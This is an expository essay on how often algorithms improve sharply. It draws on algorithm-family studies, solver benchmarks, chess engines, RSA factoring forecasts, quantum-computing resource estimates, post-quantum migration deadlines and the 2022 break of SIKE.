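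In the same year, Aaron Bernstein, Danupon Nanongkai and Christian Wulff-Nilsen published a fast method for finding shortest routes when some links have negative length, such as downhill roads on which an electric car gains charge. The classic Bellman–Ford method of the 1950s takes up to m × n steps, while theirs takes about m × (log n)^8. For a million nodes, (log n)^8 is about 2.6 × 10^10, far larger than n. Ignoring const
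factors, it becomes smaller than n only at around 10 trillion nodes. Within about a year, Karl Bringmann and colleagues reduced the power to little more than 3, which lowered that threshold to well below a million nodes. A first proof can therefore make an idea look much less practical than it turns out to be.

The 2025 result broke a narrower barrier. When no link has negative length, Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method finds shortest routes by visiting nodes in order of their distance from the start. It therefore sorts the nodes, and sorting n nodes by comparison takes about n log n steps. Many specialists regarded that as the limit. In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that a version of Dijkstra's method is, in a strong sense, as good as possible at listing the nodes in order of distance.

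But a driver who wants the distances doesn't need the nodes listed in order. Ran Duan and four colleagues found a way to calculate the distances without fully sorting the nodes, in about m × (log n)^(2/3) steps. As with Strassen's discovery, the earlier proof was right but covered a slightly different task. The speedup is at most a factor of about 2.7 for a sparse network of a million nodes and about 3.1 for a billion, and the extra bookkeeping easily cancels it.

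### When impractical algorithms become useful

A galactic algorithm can still show that a supposed limit is false, and its ideas may later work in a simpler method. Occasionally, faster hardware makes the algorithm itself practical. In 1960 Robert Gallager of MIT devised low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted messages. They were better than the codes then in use, but the computers of the time were too slow to decode them, and engineers largely ignored them. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, when computers were fast enough. Wi-Fi and 5G phone networks now use them.

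The idea was 36 years old by then, and steady progress in hardware had made it practical, much as steady progress in aircraft had made the Atlantic flight of 1919 possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven's multiplication algorithm and Babai's algorithm can't become practical this way, because no plausible growth in hardware would let computers handle the input sizes at which they are useful.

How much a new algorithm surprises theorists is often a poor guide to how much it helps in practice, because theorists usually measure the worst case as the input size n grows without limit, while users care about typical cases at the sizes they have. A discovery can therefore greatly improve performance in the worst case without helping any users. Programs can also become far more useful on typical cases without any improvement in the worst case.

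The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through n cities. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, showed how to solve it in about n² × 2^n steps, and by 2025 nobody had found a general method that replaced the 2 with a smaller number. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points in a chip-making problem. In 1976 Nicos Christofides devised a method that guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Theorists spent decades trying to improve that guarantee, and in 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved it by about one part in 10^36.

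### Problems without a breakthrough

The cases above are famous because somebody succeeded. Michael Garey and David Johnson's textbook *Computers and Intractability* (1979) offers a small sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. It lists 12 problems that nobody had either solved with a polynomial-time algorithm or proved NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a large family that includes a yes-or-no version of the traveling salesman problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

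By 2025 researchers had found polynomial-time algorithms for five of Garey and Johnson's 12 problems, including linear programming and primality testing. They had shown another five to be at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The other two, graph isomorphism and a three-processor scheduling problem, were still unresolved. Garey and Johnson chose problems that looked undecided, so five in 12 surely overstates how often problems that experts believe to be hard turn out to have fast algorithms.

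Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, and biologists use versions of it to compare DNA. The standard method of the 1970s takes n² steps for texts of length n, and half a century of later work has improved on it only by logarithmic factors. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk gave a reason for this by showing that a substantially faster method, such as one taking n^1.9 steps, would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called satisfiability.

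Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false choices can be made to meet every condition in a long list. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the conjecture is roughly that no method can do much better in the worst case. Specialists never unanimously accepted it. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT says he is on record as not believing it, although his attempts to refute it failed. He adds that programs solve satisfiability problems fairly well in practice.

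Late in 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its AI models had disproved the weaker exponential time hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the method takes less than exponential time whenever each condition involves at most a fixed number of choices. Williams is helping to lead the group that will verify the proof, along with Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI cautions, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, that practical improvements will need much more research. If the proof holds, the strong version of the hypothesis is false too. Backurs and Indyk's argument would then no longer be a reason to think that edit distance needs n² steps, but nobody would yet have a faster way to compute it.

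## How often large gains occur

Garey and Johnson's 12 problems are too few to show how often algorithms improve by large factors. Sherry and Thompson also started with problems instead of discoveries, but covered many more. They took 11 fields of computing taught at leading universities and chose a popular textbook in each field for every decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They then noted which problems the textbook authors thought important. They found 113 algorithm families in the 57 textbooks and traced the families' histories through more than 1,137 research papers.

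A family contains eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 of those after the first lowered the worst-case running time. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

### How the steps are calculated

On Sherry and Thompson's graphs, each family's history looks like a staircase. The height of a step is the number of operations the old algorithm needs divided by the number the new one needs, for a chosen problem size n. In the maximum subarray problem, for example, the task is to find the stretch of a list with the largest total, such as a company's most profitable run of consecutive days. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977. For a list of a million numbers, the steps are as follows:

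| Algorithm | Growth | Operations | Height of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (1977) | n³ | 10^18 | |
| Grenander (by 1979) | n² | 10^12 | 1,000,000 |
| Shamos (by 1979) | n log n | 2 × 10^7 | 50,000 |
| Kadane (1982) | n | 10^6 | 20 |

The total gain is a factor of a trillion in five years. No later method has improved the growth rate, and none can, because any method must read the whole list.

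Sherry and Thompson calculate a yearly rate by taking the t-th root of the total gain, where t is the number of years, and subtracting one. A trillionfold gain over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019 averages 93% a year, although all of it came in the first five years. The yearly rates are useful for comparing algorithms with hardware, but they don't show how uneven the progress was.

The figure of 1,000% a year needs even more care because it comes from families that moved from exponential to polynomial time. If a new algorithm replaces 2^n operations with n³, the gain for 1,000 items is a factor of about 10^292, which over 50 years is 700,000-fold every year. No user saw a program speed up like that, since the exponential method could never have finished. The 14% measures how often researchers made a hopeless calculation feasible, not the share of working programs that became enormously faster.

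The comparison with hardware depends heavily on problem size:

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items, which few users have.

Sherry and Thompson also estimated how often algorithms move from one class of running time to another. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that took n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of being replaced by one that took n², and an n² algorithm had a 0.5% chance of being replaced by one that took n. At those rates, about one n³ problem in seven and one n² problem in 20 would improve this way within a decade. With a million items, either improvement can cut the number of steps by a factor of a million. Some of the improvements were smaller,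 because Sherry and Thompson rounded growth rates up, counting n^2.7, for instance, as n³.

Those averages are probably too high for today. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, and the easier discoveries may already have been made. Researchers may also have turned to approximate methods, which the study excludes along with quantum algorithms, reductions in memory use, and programs that spread the same work over many processors.

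### Progress in six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined how well programs performed in practice in satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, and that progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years.

For satisfiability (SAT), she used the results of a regular competition between SAT-solving programs. She summarizes their improvement as 5 to 15% a year, but her tables imply that solving times fell by 12 to 29% a year, depending on the type of problem. Changes for individual problems varied far more. Among the 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, the best time barely changed in two years for some, fell almost to zero for others, and became two to ten times longer for a few. Solving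 times tended to fall most for problems that were slow to solve at first.

Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, where a 50-point advantage means an expected score of about 57%. Grace attributed roughly half of this gain to hardware, with a wide margin of error. Progress was smooth except in 2008, when a program called Rybka 3 brought a large jump, after which she found no clear progress up to 2013. This is the four-year jump that AI Impacts found in chess ratings. Its data came from a Swedish list that switched to faster computers at about the same time, and the switch alone raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Two other lists that hadn't changed their hardware also showed a jump, so better software caused some of it.

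Of the fields Grace examined, mixed-integer programming improved fastest. This is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Solvers roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, although some new versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

She warned that many of her figures were probably optimistic, because people write about the algorithms that improve fastest. One of her sources on physics, a report arguing for large-scale simulation, attributed three orders of magnitude of progress in one type of calculation between 1970 and 1995 to computers and another seven to algorithms. She gave more weight to competitions and to problems chosen before the progress happened.

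Data on SAT solvers show how much the choice of problems can affect estimates of progress. João Marques-Silva, a specialist in the field, chose problems that illustrated the solvers' progress. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain in two years. Better hardware can account for only a small part of that. Anyone who took this gain as typical would expect far faster progress than the SAT competitions recorded.

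### Old programs on new computers

A more direct way to separate algorithms from hardware is to swap them. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. They gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, the solvers finished the following shares:

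| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one, but the two combinations tied at 124 when every problem finished by at least one solver in the group was counted. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but cautioned that other solvers or problems might give a different result.

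The table also shows why nobody can divide the improvement exactly between hardware and software. New hardware alone adds about 14 percentage points and new software alone about 20, but together they add 69. Half of the improvement appears only when a new solver runs on a new computer. One likely reason is that programmers tune solvers for the computers of their day. The solver that won the 2019 competition finished only 77 problems on the 1999 computer, fewer than a 2003 solver finished on the 2019 computer.

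The experiment also began too late to capture the largest jump, which came in the late 1990s when solvers started to use clause learning. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, a clause-learning solver records the cause and avoids repeating it. All three old solvers already did this. Fichte and colleagues separately tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from several periods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his version of the older method solved four problems and his clause-learning version solved 98. The older method by itself gained nothing from twenty years of better hardware, since it had solved six problems on the 1999 computer. But with a program that simplified the problems first, its total rose from four to 45.

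*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers for linear and mixed-integer programming from the start and end of that period. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster, or 22% a year, for mixed-integer ones. Those averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers failed to solve 149 within a day even on a modern computer, while the new ones typically took under two minutes.

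Chess is harder to test this way, because rating lists usually record old programs on old machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a list that rated a 1997 program, Fritz 5.32, on a 1990s Pentium and Stockfish 14 on a processor that examined about 37 million positions per move, so the difference in their ratings reflects both software and hardware. A cleaner test would measure the software gain by how much more computing time the weaker program needed to match the stronger one. One participant in an online discussion of such tests reported that modern versions of Stockfish beat historical programs on equal hardware, except on computers with too little memory to load Stockfish.

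### The 43-million-fold speedup

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's study, repeats his account of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about one minute by 2003. Of this 43-million-fold gain, Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited the case to support the claim that, in many areas, algorithms had improved far faster than processors.

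The 82-year figure must be an estimate, because the calculation would have ended in 2070. The example also comes from one of the fastest-improving fields, and Grace thought it "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Speedups within this field vary widely. Koch and colleagues compared old solvers on a Pentium III with new solvers on a modern computer and measured a speedup by a factor of 33 on one problem and nearly 44,000 on another.

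Averages over many problems are more representative, but they also depend on how researchers count unfinished runs. From a single set of results, Koch and colleagues calculated that the new mixed-integer solvers were 37 times faster if they stopped every run after an hour and counted unfinished runs as taking an hour. With a 24-hour limit, the solvers were 335 times faster. Counting each unfinished run as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised the factor to 8,125.

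This helps to explain why published figures disagree so widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the gain from mixed-integer software between 1991 and 2015 at 780,000-fold, and multiplies this by a hardware gain of 570,000-fold to get a combined gain of about 450 billion. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, which would be about 28,000-fold between 1991 and 2007. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of a 1991 solver with a 2007 one that found an average speedup of only 68-fold. The 1991 solver finished just 15% of the problems within the time limit, and cutting off the other runs made it look faster than it was.

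### Why some records are jagged and others smooth

Sherry and Thompson's staircases track the worst case of one problem, such as sorting, and move only when someone proves a better growth rate. Grace's smooth benchmark curves average results over hundreds of specific cases, which a method such as clause learning can solve faster without changing the worst case.

Average speed can also rise smoothly when every instance improves in a single jump. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 instances, and each becomes 100 times faster once, in a random year out of 20. About 50 instances would jump each year, raising the average speed (the geometric mean, which suits ratios) by about 26%. With random variation, the increase would be between 22% and 30% in two years out of three. Hernandez and Brown partly attribute the smooth trend in mixed-integer programming to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty.

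Koch and colleagues describe this pattern in the individual instances behind their averages. A mixed-integer problem usually goes from unsolvable to solved because of a better algorithm. Solving times then fall steadily as both algorithms and hardware improve, until the problem is easy and only hardware makes much difference. One of their examples is a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it became public in 2008. A solver finished it in 2009 after 139 days, and about a decade later solvers needed 16.5 hours on a much larger computer.

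Averaging smooths out jumps that come at different times, but the average still jumps when one idea helps most instances at once. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart of solver speeds in which one new version of the solver CPLEX was almost ten times faster than the last. Its programmers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. The chart labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because much of the mathematics had already been published in journals, some of it as early as the 1950s. At a doubling every 13 months, a tenfold gain equals about three and a half years of progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

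Jumps that large seem to have become rarer in this field. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of instances than the last, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes progress to decades of small improvements rather than to any single technique. Benchmarks also leave out some of the biggest jumps by design, those that make an unsolvable problem solvable. The collection that Koch and colleagues used included only instances that at least one solver could finish within four hours, so every problem was already solvable when it was added.

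### The dispute over the base rate

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano started an online argument that centers on the choice between these records. He offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments with old and new chess programs, hoping to learn how easy it is to improve software. He chose chess because it has a long history and a clear, consistent measure of performance.

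A critic replied that chess was a bad example, because a problem that occupies researchers for decades must be one where progress is unusually slow. On other problems, the critic argued, a single paper had cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude or made an impossible task easy. Christiano answered that he knew of very few such cases among problems anyone cared about, because researchers had usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. He was willing to offer similar prizes for studies of factoring and primality testing. He also expected AI that helps with research to improve more like chess, SAT, factoring and image classification than like multiplication.

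Gains of 20 orders of magnitude exist on paper. Going from 2^n steps to n³ gives a larger gain than that with only 100 items, and 31% of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families began with an exponential algorithm or worse. But the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method. The whole trillionfold gain in the maximum subarray problem came within five years of Grenander proposing the problem. In sorting, Konrad Zuse wrote down insertion sort, a slow method, in 1945, the same year as von Neumann's merge sort. The most celebrated theoretical advances in linear programming and primality testing also came when users already had methods that worked.

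The record therefore favors Christiano on gains of 20 orders of magnitude, but smaller jumps did occur on problems that people were already working on. Clause learning made some SAT problems thousands of times faster to solve, and cutting planes made a commercial product almost ten times faster on average. A participant in a similar discussion guessed that large jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured in orders of magnitude. In mixed-integer programming, cutting planes alone contributed about one of the nearly six orders of magnitude that software gained between 1991 and 2015, or about 17%. This is only one field, with an unusually large jump, but it suggests that the guess is not absurd.

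Christiano's condition also has a weakness, because people tend to care about problems they have some hope of solving. If a breakthrough makes a hopeless task easy, demand may appear only afterward, and the case then looks like one that nobody had cared about. Koch and colleagues describe a similar bias in their own field. Users write models to suit the solvers they have, so the collections contain few models that current solvers handle badly, which are the ones a breakthrough would help most.

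## Forecasts about code-breaking and quantum computers that better algorithms upset

Cryptographers need problems that stay too hard for anyone to solve without the key, and they publish estimates of how long their codes would take to break. Some of those estimates are decades old, so we can check them against what happened.

### The 129-digit challenge

RSA is an encryption system named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but reading the message requires the two large primes that multiply to give that number. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product, called factoring, is very slow.

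In August 1977 *A new kind of cipher*, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a product of 125 or 126 digits with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day would take "about 40 quadrillion years". The cipher's inventors admitted they could not prove that nobody would ever find a fast method, but they thought the chance of it "extremely remote". They offered $100 to the first reader who decoded a message encrypted with a 129-digit number.

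The prize went to Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who describe their work in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. The title is the decoded message. About 600 volunteers ran the team's program on more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days, and the team found the factors on 2 April 1994.

Faster computers explain none of Rivest's error, because he had assumed a machine that still did not exist in 1994. It could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second, a speed Atkins and colleagues thought special hardware might just reach. They rated the machine at about 3 million mips (million instructions per second). Their own computation took 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years, and the network that ran it averaged around 8,000 mips, which made it several hundred times slower than the machine Rivest had assumed.

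The network did make the wait bearable. A single good workstation would have needed about 120 years, some 200 times as long. But the error itself came from the algorithms, as the times on Rivest's imaginary machine show:

| Basis of the estimate | Time on Rivest's machine |
|---|---|
| Rivest's figure (1977) | 40 quadrillion years |
| Pollard's rho method (1975) | 4 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method (1985) | About two months |
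| Quadratic sieve (1981), used in 1994 | Less than a day |

The first two rows are for a slightly smaller number than the last two. Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure. Atkins and colleagues suspected that he had used the rho method and miscounted the zeros, which would account for a factor of ten. Better algorithms account for the remaining 18 or more orders of magnitude.

Most of that improvement came from ideas that already existed around the time of the forecast, which failed mainly because it did not use them. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first method with a fundamentally better growth rate to 1975, two years before Gardner's column, although nobody had yet published an analysis of its running time. In 1978, about a year after the column, the RSA inventors themselves published a formula for the running time of a faster method by Richard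 Schroeppel. For the 129-digit number, it gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, or some 20 years at a billion operations a second. Atkins and colleagues warn that the formula leaves out terms that can matter a lot, but even a figure a thousand times higher would be about 20,000 years, far less than the forecast's 40 quadrillion.

A more cautious forecast failed as well. In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. Mark Manasse and Arjen Lenstra factored a 100-digit challenge number in April 1991.

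### A smooth record

Factoring records have grown by a few digits a year, nothing like a collapse from quadrillions of years to one day. Grace found that the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over the two decades before 2013. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* lists the early steps as 100 digits in April 1991, 120 in June 1993, 129 in April 1994, 140 in February 1999 and 155 that August. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* covers the next large advance, in December 2009. Fabrice Boudot and colleagues reached 240 digits in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. Between the 232-digit and 250-digit records, growth slowed to under two digits a year.

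Factoring records are measured in digits, which makes sudden gains in efficiency look small. For numbers of around 129 digits, each extra digit adds about a fifth to the work of factoring with the quadratic sieve, so a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the record by only about 12 digits. A thousandfold gain would raise it by about as much as six or seven years of normal progress.

The factoring record also rises when people use more computing time. According to the Wikipedia table *RSA numbers*, the 100-digit number factored in 1991 took about 7 mips-years, and the 120-digit number factored in 1993 took 835. Both computations used versions of the quadratic sieve, as did the 129-digit one, so the record grew in those three years more because of added computing time than because of new mathematics.

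Grace could not tell how much of the longer trend came from hardware, which became about 10,000 times more powerful over the two decades she studied. The standard growth formulas give a rough answer. With 10,000 times more computation, a 120-digit factoring record would grow by about 50 digits using the quadratic sieve, or about 70 using its successor, the number field sieve. The record rose by roughly 110 digits, so the remaining 40 to 60 must have come from better methods and bigger budgets.

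Atkins and colleagues handled the next forecast better than Rivest had handled his. They estimated that a 512-bit number (155 digits), then a common size for RSA keys, would take at least 500,000 mips-years to factor with their program, but immediately warned that the newer number field sieve might make this estimate a poor guide and declined to make a firm prediction. The team that factored such a number in 1999 used the number field sieve and needed about 8,000 mips-years, roughly one-sixtieth of the estimate.

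### Estimates for a machine that does not exist

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. No computer that could run his algorithm existed yet, but cryptographers could now try to forecast how large one would have to be to break codes.

A quantum computer's size is measured in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits make errors so often that engineers must combine hundreds or thousands of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the size needed to break RSA encryption usually assume a 2,048-bit (617-digit) number. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that this would take about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million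 noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) then lowered it to under a million, with a running time of less than a week.

The 2025 estimate is the clearest example of an algorithmic gain because Gidney kept every hardware assumption from 2019: the same grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbors, with the same error rate and speed. Part of the reduction came from storing idle qubits more densely, and part came from using fewer logical qubits. Gidney recalls that specialists widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits, but in 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do it with little more than half as many.

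Their method looked impractical because it needed 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney soon reduced the number to 6.5 billion. A similarly quick improvement followed the shortest-route algorithm of 2022.

Gidney could see no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. Three papers in 2026 changed them:

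| Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 3 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

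The last column multiplies qubits by days, using Gidney's figures before he rounded them up.

Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, allow connections between qubits that are not neighbors, which lets a more compact error-correcting code protect many logical qubits at once. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms that lasers can move. The 10,000 in their title applies to breaking elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys than RSA. Breaking RSA would take at least 11,000 qubits, and a machine that small would run for years. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use a type of qubit that almost never suffers one of the two main kinds of error.

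From 2019 to March 2026 the number of qubits needed fell about 200-fold, while the number of qubit-days hardly changed. Researchers had mostly found ways to use a smaller machine for longer. The last column understates the efficiency of the atomic design, because each of its error-correction cycles takes a thousand times as long as in the other designs. The reduction in qubits still matters for forecasts, since the number required is what stops anyone from building the machine. Cain and colleagues say today's most advanced processors have a few hundred qubits at most. If that number doubled every year, cutting the requirement from 20 million to 1 million would bring the date forward by a little over four years, and a further cut to 100,000 would bring it forward by another three.

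Those three years don't apply to every 2026 design. Webster and colleagues' design connects each qubit to ten others, and Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, point out that its codes still lack efficient decoders and extensive simulations. Pappalardo and colleagues' estimate of 22,593 cat qubits assumes that the rarer kind of error affects a qubit about once a century, far less often than in any experiment so far. If it happened once an hour, the design would need about 45,000. Low qubit counts are also good publicity for the companies that employ some of these researchers. Pappalardo and colleagues work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and Cain and most of the atomic team's other members work for another company.

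Pappalardo and colleagues attribute the progress since 1994 to better algorithms, hardware designs and error correction. By their count, these reduced the qubit-days required by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years. The papers behind this reduction did not improve any physical machine. Their hardware improvements are assumptions, so a forecaster should count them only when someone demonstrates them.

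Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve encryption in minutes, a nearly 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates. They withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a design of the stated size exists without revealing it. If more groups withhold their designs, or publish nothing, the public record will understate how much the algorithms have improved.

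### Which deadlines moved

Organizations can replace RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should resist quantum ones. In a 2024 draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed discouraging the old systems after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Gidney endorsed those dates when he published his smaller estimate. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but wrote that he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

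Google chose an earlier date, announcing on 25 March 2026 that it aimed to complete its own migration by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026). Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives three reasons: progress in quantum hardware, in error correction and in estimates of the resources needed for factoring. The digital-rights group EFF attributes the new date to two new papers. The papers may explain the timing, but better algorithms are only part of Google's stated reasons.

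Three months later, the US government brought forward its deadlines for the most important federal systems. A 2022 memo had set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. An executive order of 22 June 2026 requires agencies to convert these systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 for establishing shared keys and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. The date for everything else is still 2035.

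The stated reasons for the new federal timeline have less to do with algorithms. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* calls the timeline a recalibration, since the 2022 memo came before NIST finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The White House budget office said that advances in quantum computing could make current encryption vulnerable within the next decade, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. In October, NIST followed with guidance on which systems to convert first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). The smaller estimates may well have influenced officials, but only Google named them as a reason.

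### When the ordinary computer catches up

Better algorithms have also made quantum computers look less impressive. In October 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had finished in 200 seconds a calculation that would take Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, 10,000 years. The task was to produce random numbers with the statistical pattern of a particular quantum circuit. It had no practical use, and Google chose it because it is so hard for ordinary computers.

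IBM, which had built Summit, replied within days that the machine could finish the task in two and a half days. Google had assumed that the intermediate results would not fit in Summit's memory, and IBM proposed storing them on its hard disks. Nobody carried out that plan, but in 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang ran a simulation of comparable quality in about 15 hours. They used 512 graphics processors, while Summit has more than 27,000. Their run took about one six-millionth of the 10,000 years that Google had estimated two years earlier.

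Google's researchers had partly foreseen this, predicting in their paper that simulations would need less computation but that larger quantum processors would stay ahead. In December 2024 Google announced that a newer chip, Willow, had taken under five minutes to do a task of the same kind that would take a top supercomputer 10^25 years. That figure, too, is an estimate based on the best methods known at the time.

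Unless it contains a mistake, an estimate of how long the best known algorithm would take can only fall as people find better ones. Forecasters should therefore read both Rivest's 40 quadrillion years and Google's 10,000 years as upper limits, even if Rivest and Google offered them as best guesses.

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. Its running time grew so slowly with the number of customers and products that it was exponentially faster than any known ordinary algorithm. Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it, a problem her adviser Scott Aaronson had suggested. In 2018, like Karatsuba, she found a faster algorithm instead. Its running time also grows very slowly with the size of the data, so the quantum algorithm lost its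 exponential advantage.

Tang's result changed theory more than practice. Stores already had other ways to recommend products, and when Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues later tested algorithms of this type, they found that the algorithms worked well only on enormous tables of data with an unusually simple structure. But other researchers soon used Tang's approach to remove the exponential advantage from several more quantum algorithms for machine learning. Anyone who had counted each of those algorithms as a separate reason to expect useful quantum computers now had several fewer reasons.

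### The collapse of SIKE

A new algorithm broke SIKE, one candidate to replace RSA, without any quantum computer. SIKE was an encryption scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, an idea David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. It entered NIST's public competition in 2017 and passed three rounds of review. In July 2022 NIST chose four other schemes to become standards and kept SIKE as one of four candidates for further study.

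Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives their time as 62 minutes, which was for the smallest version on a single processor core. The designers had meant that version to be as hard to break as a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. The largest version took about 21 hours. The break depended on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before the scheme was designed. Probably few cryptographers knew that branch of geometry.

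In February of the same year, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme and NIST finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow and SIKE had both survived years of expert review, yet they failed within six months of each other. Both were newer and less studied than RSA, which is some reason to trust older problems more. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should now put as much effort into quantum attacks on the replacement schemes as they have put into Shor's algorithm, because confidence in those schemes depends on nobody having found an efficient quantum attack.

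### How planners allow for jumps

A safety margin protects against gains like those in factoring on ordinary computers. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 200 billion times as much work as factoring the record 250-digit number did. Even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which would be extraordinary, it would still take about 200 million times as much work as the record.

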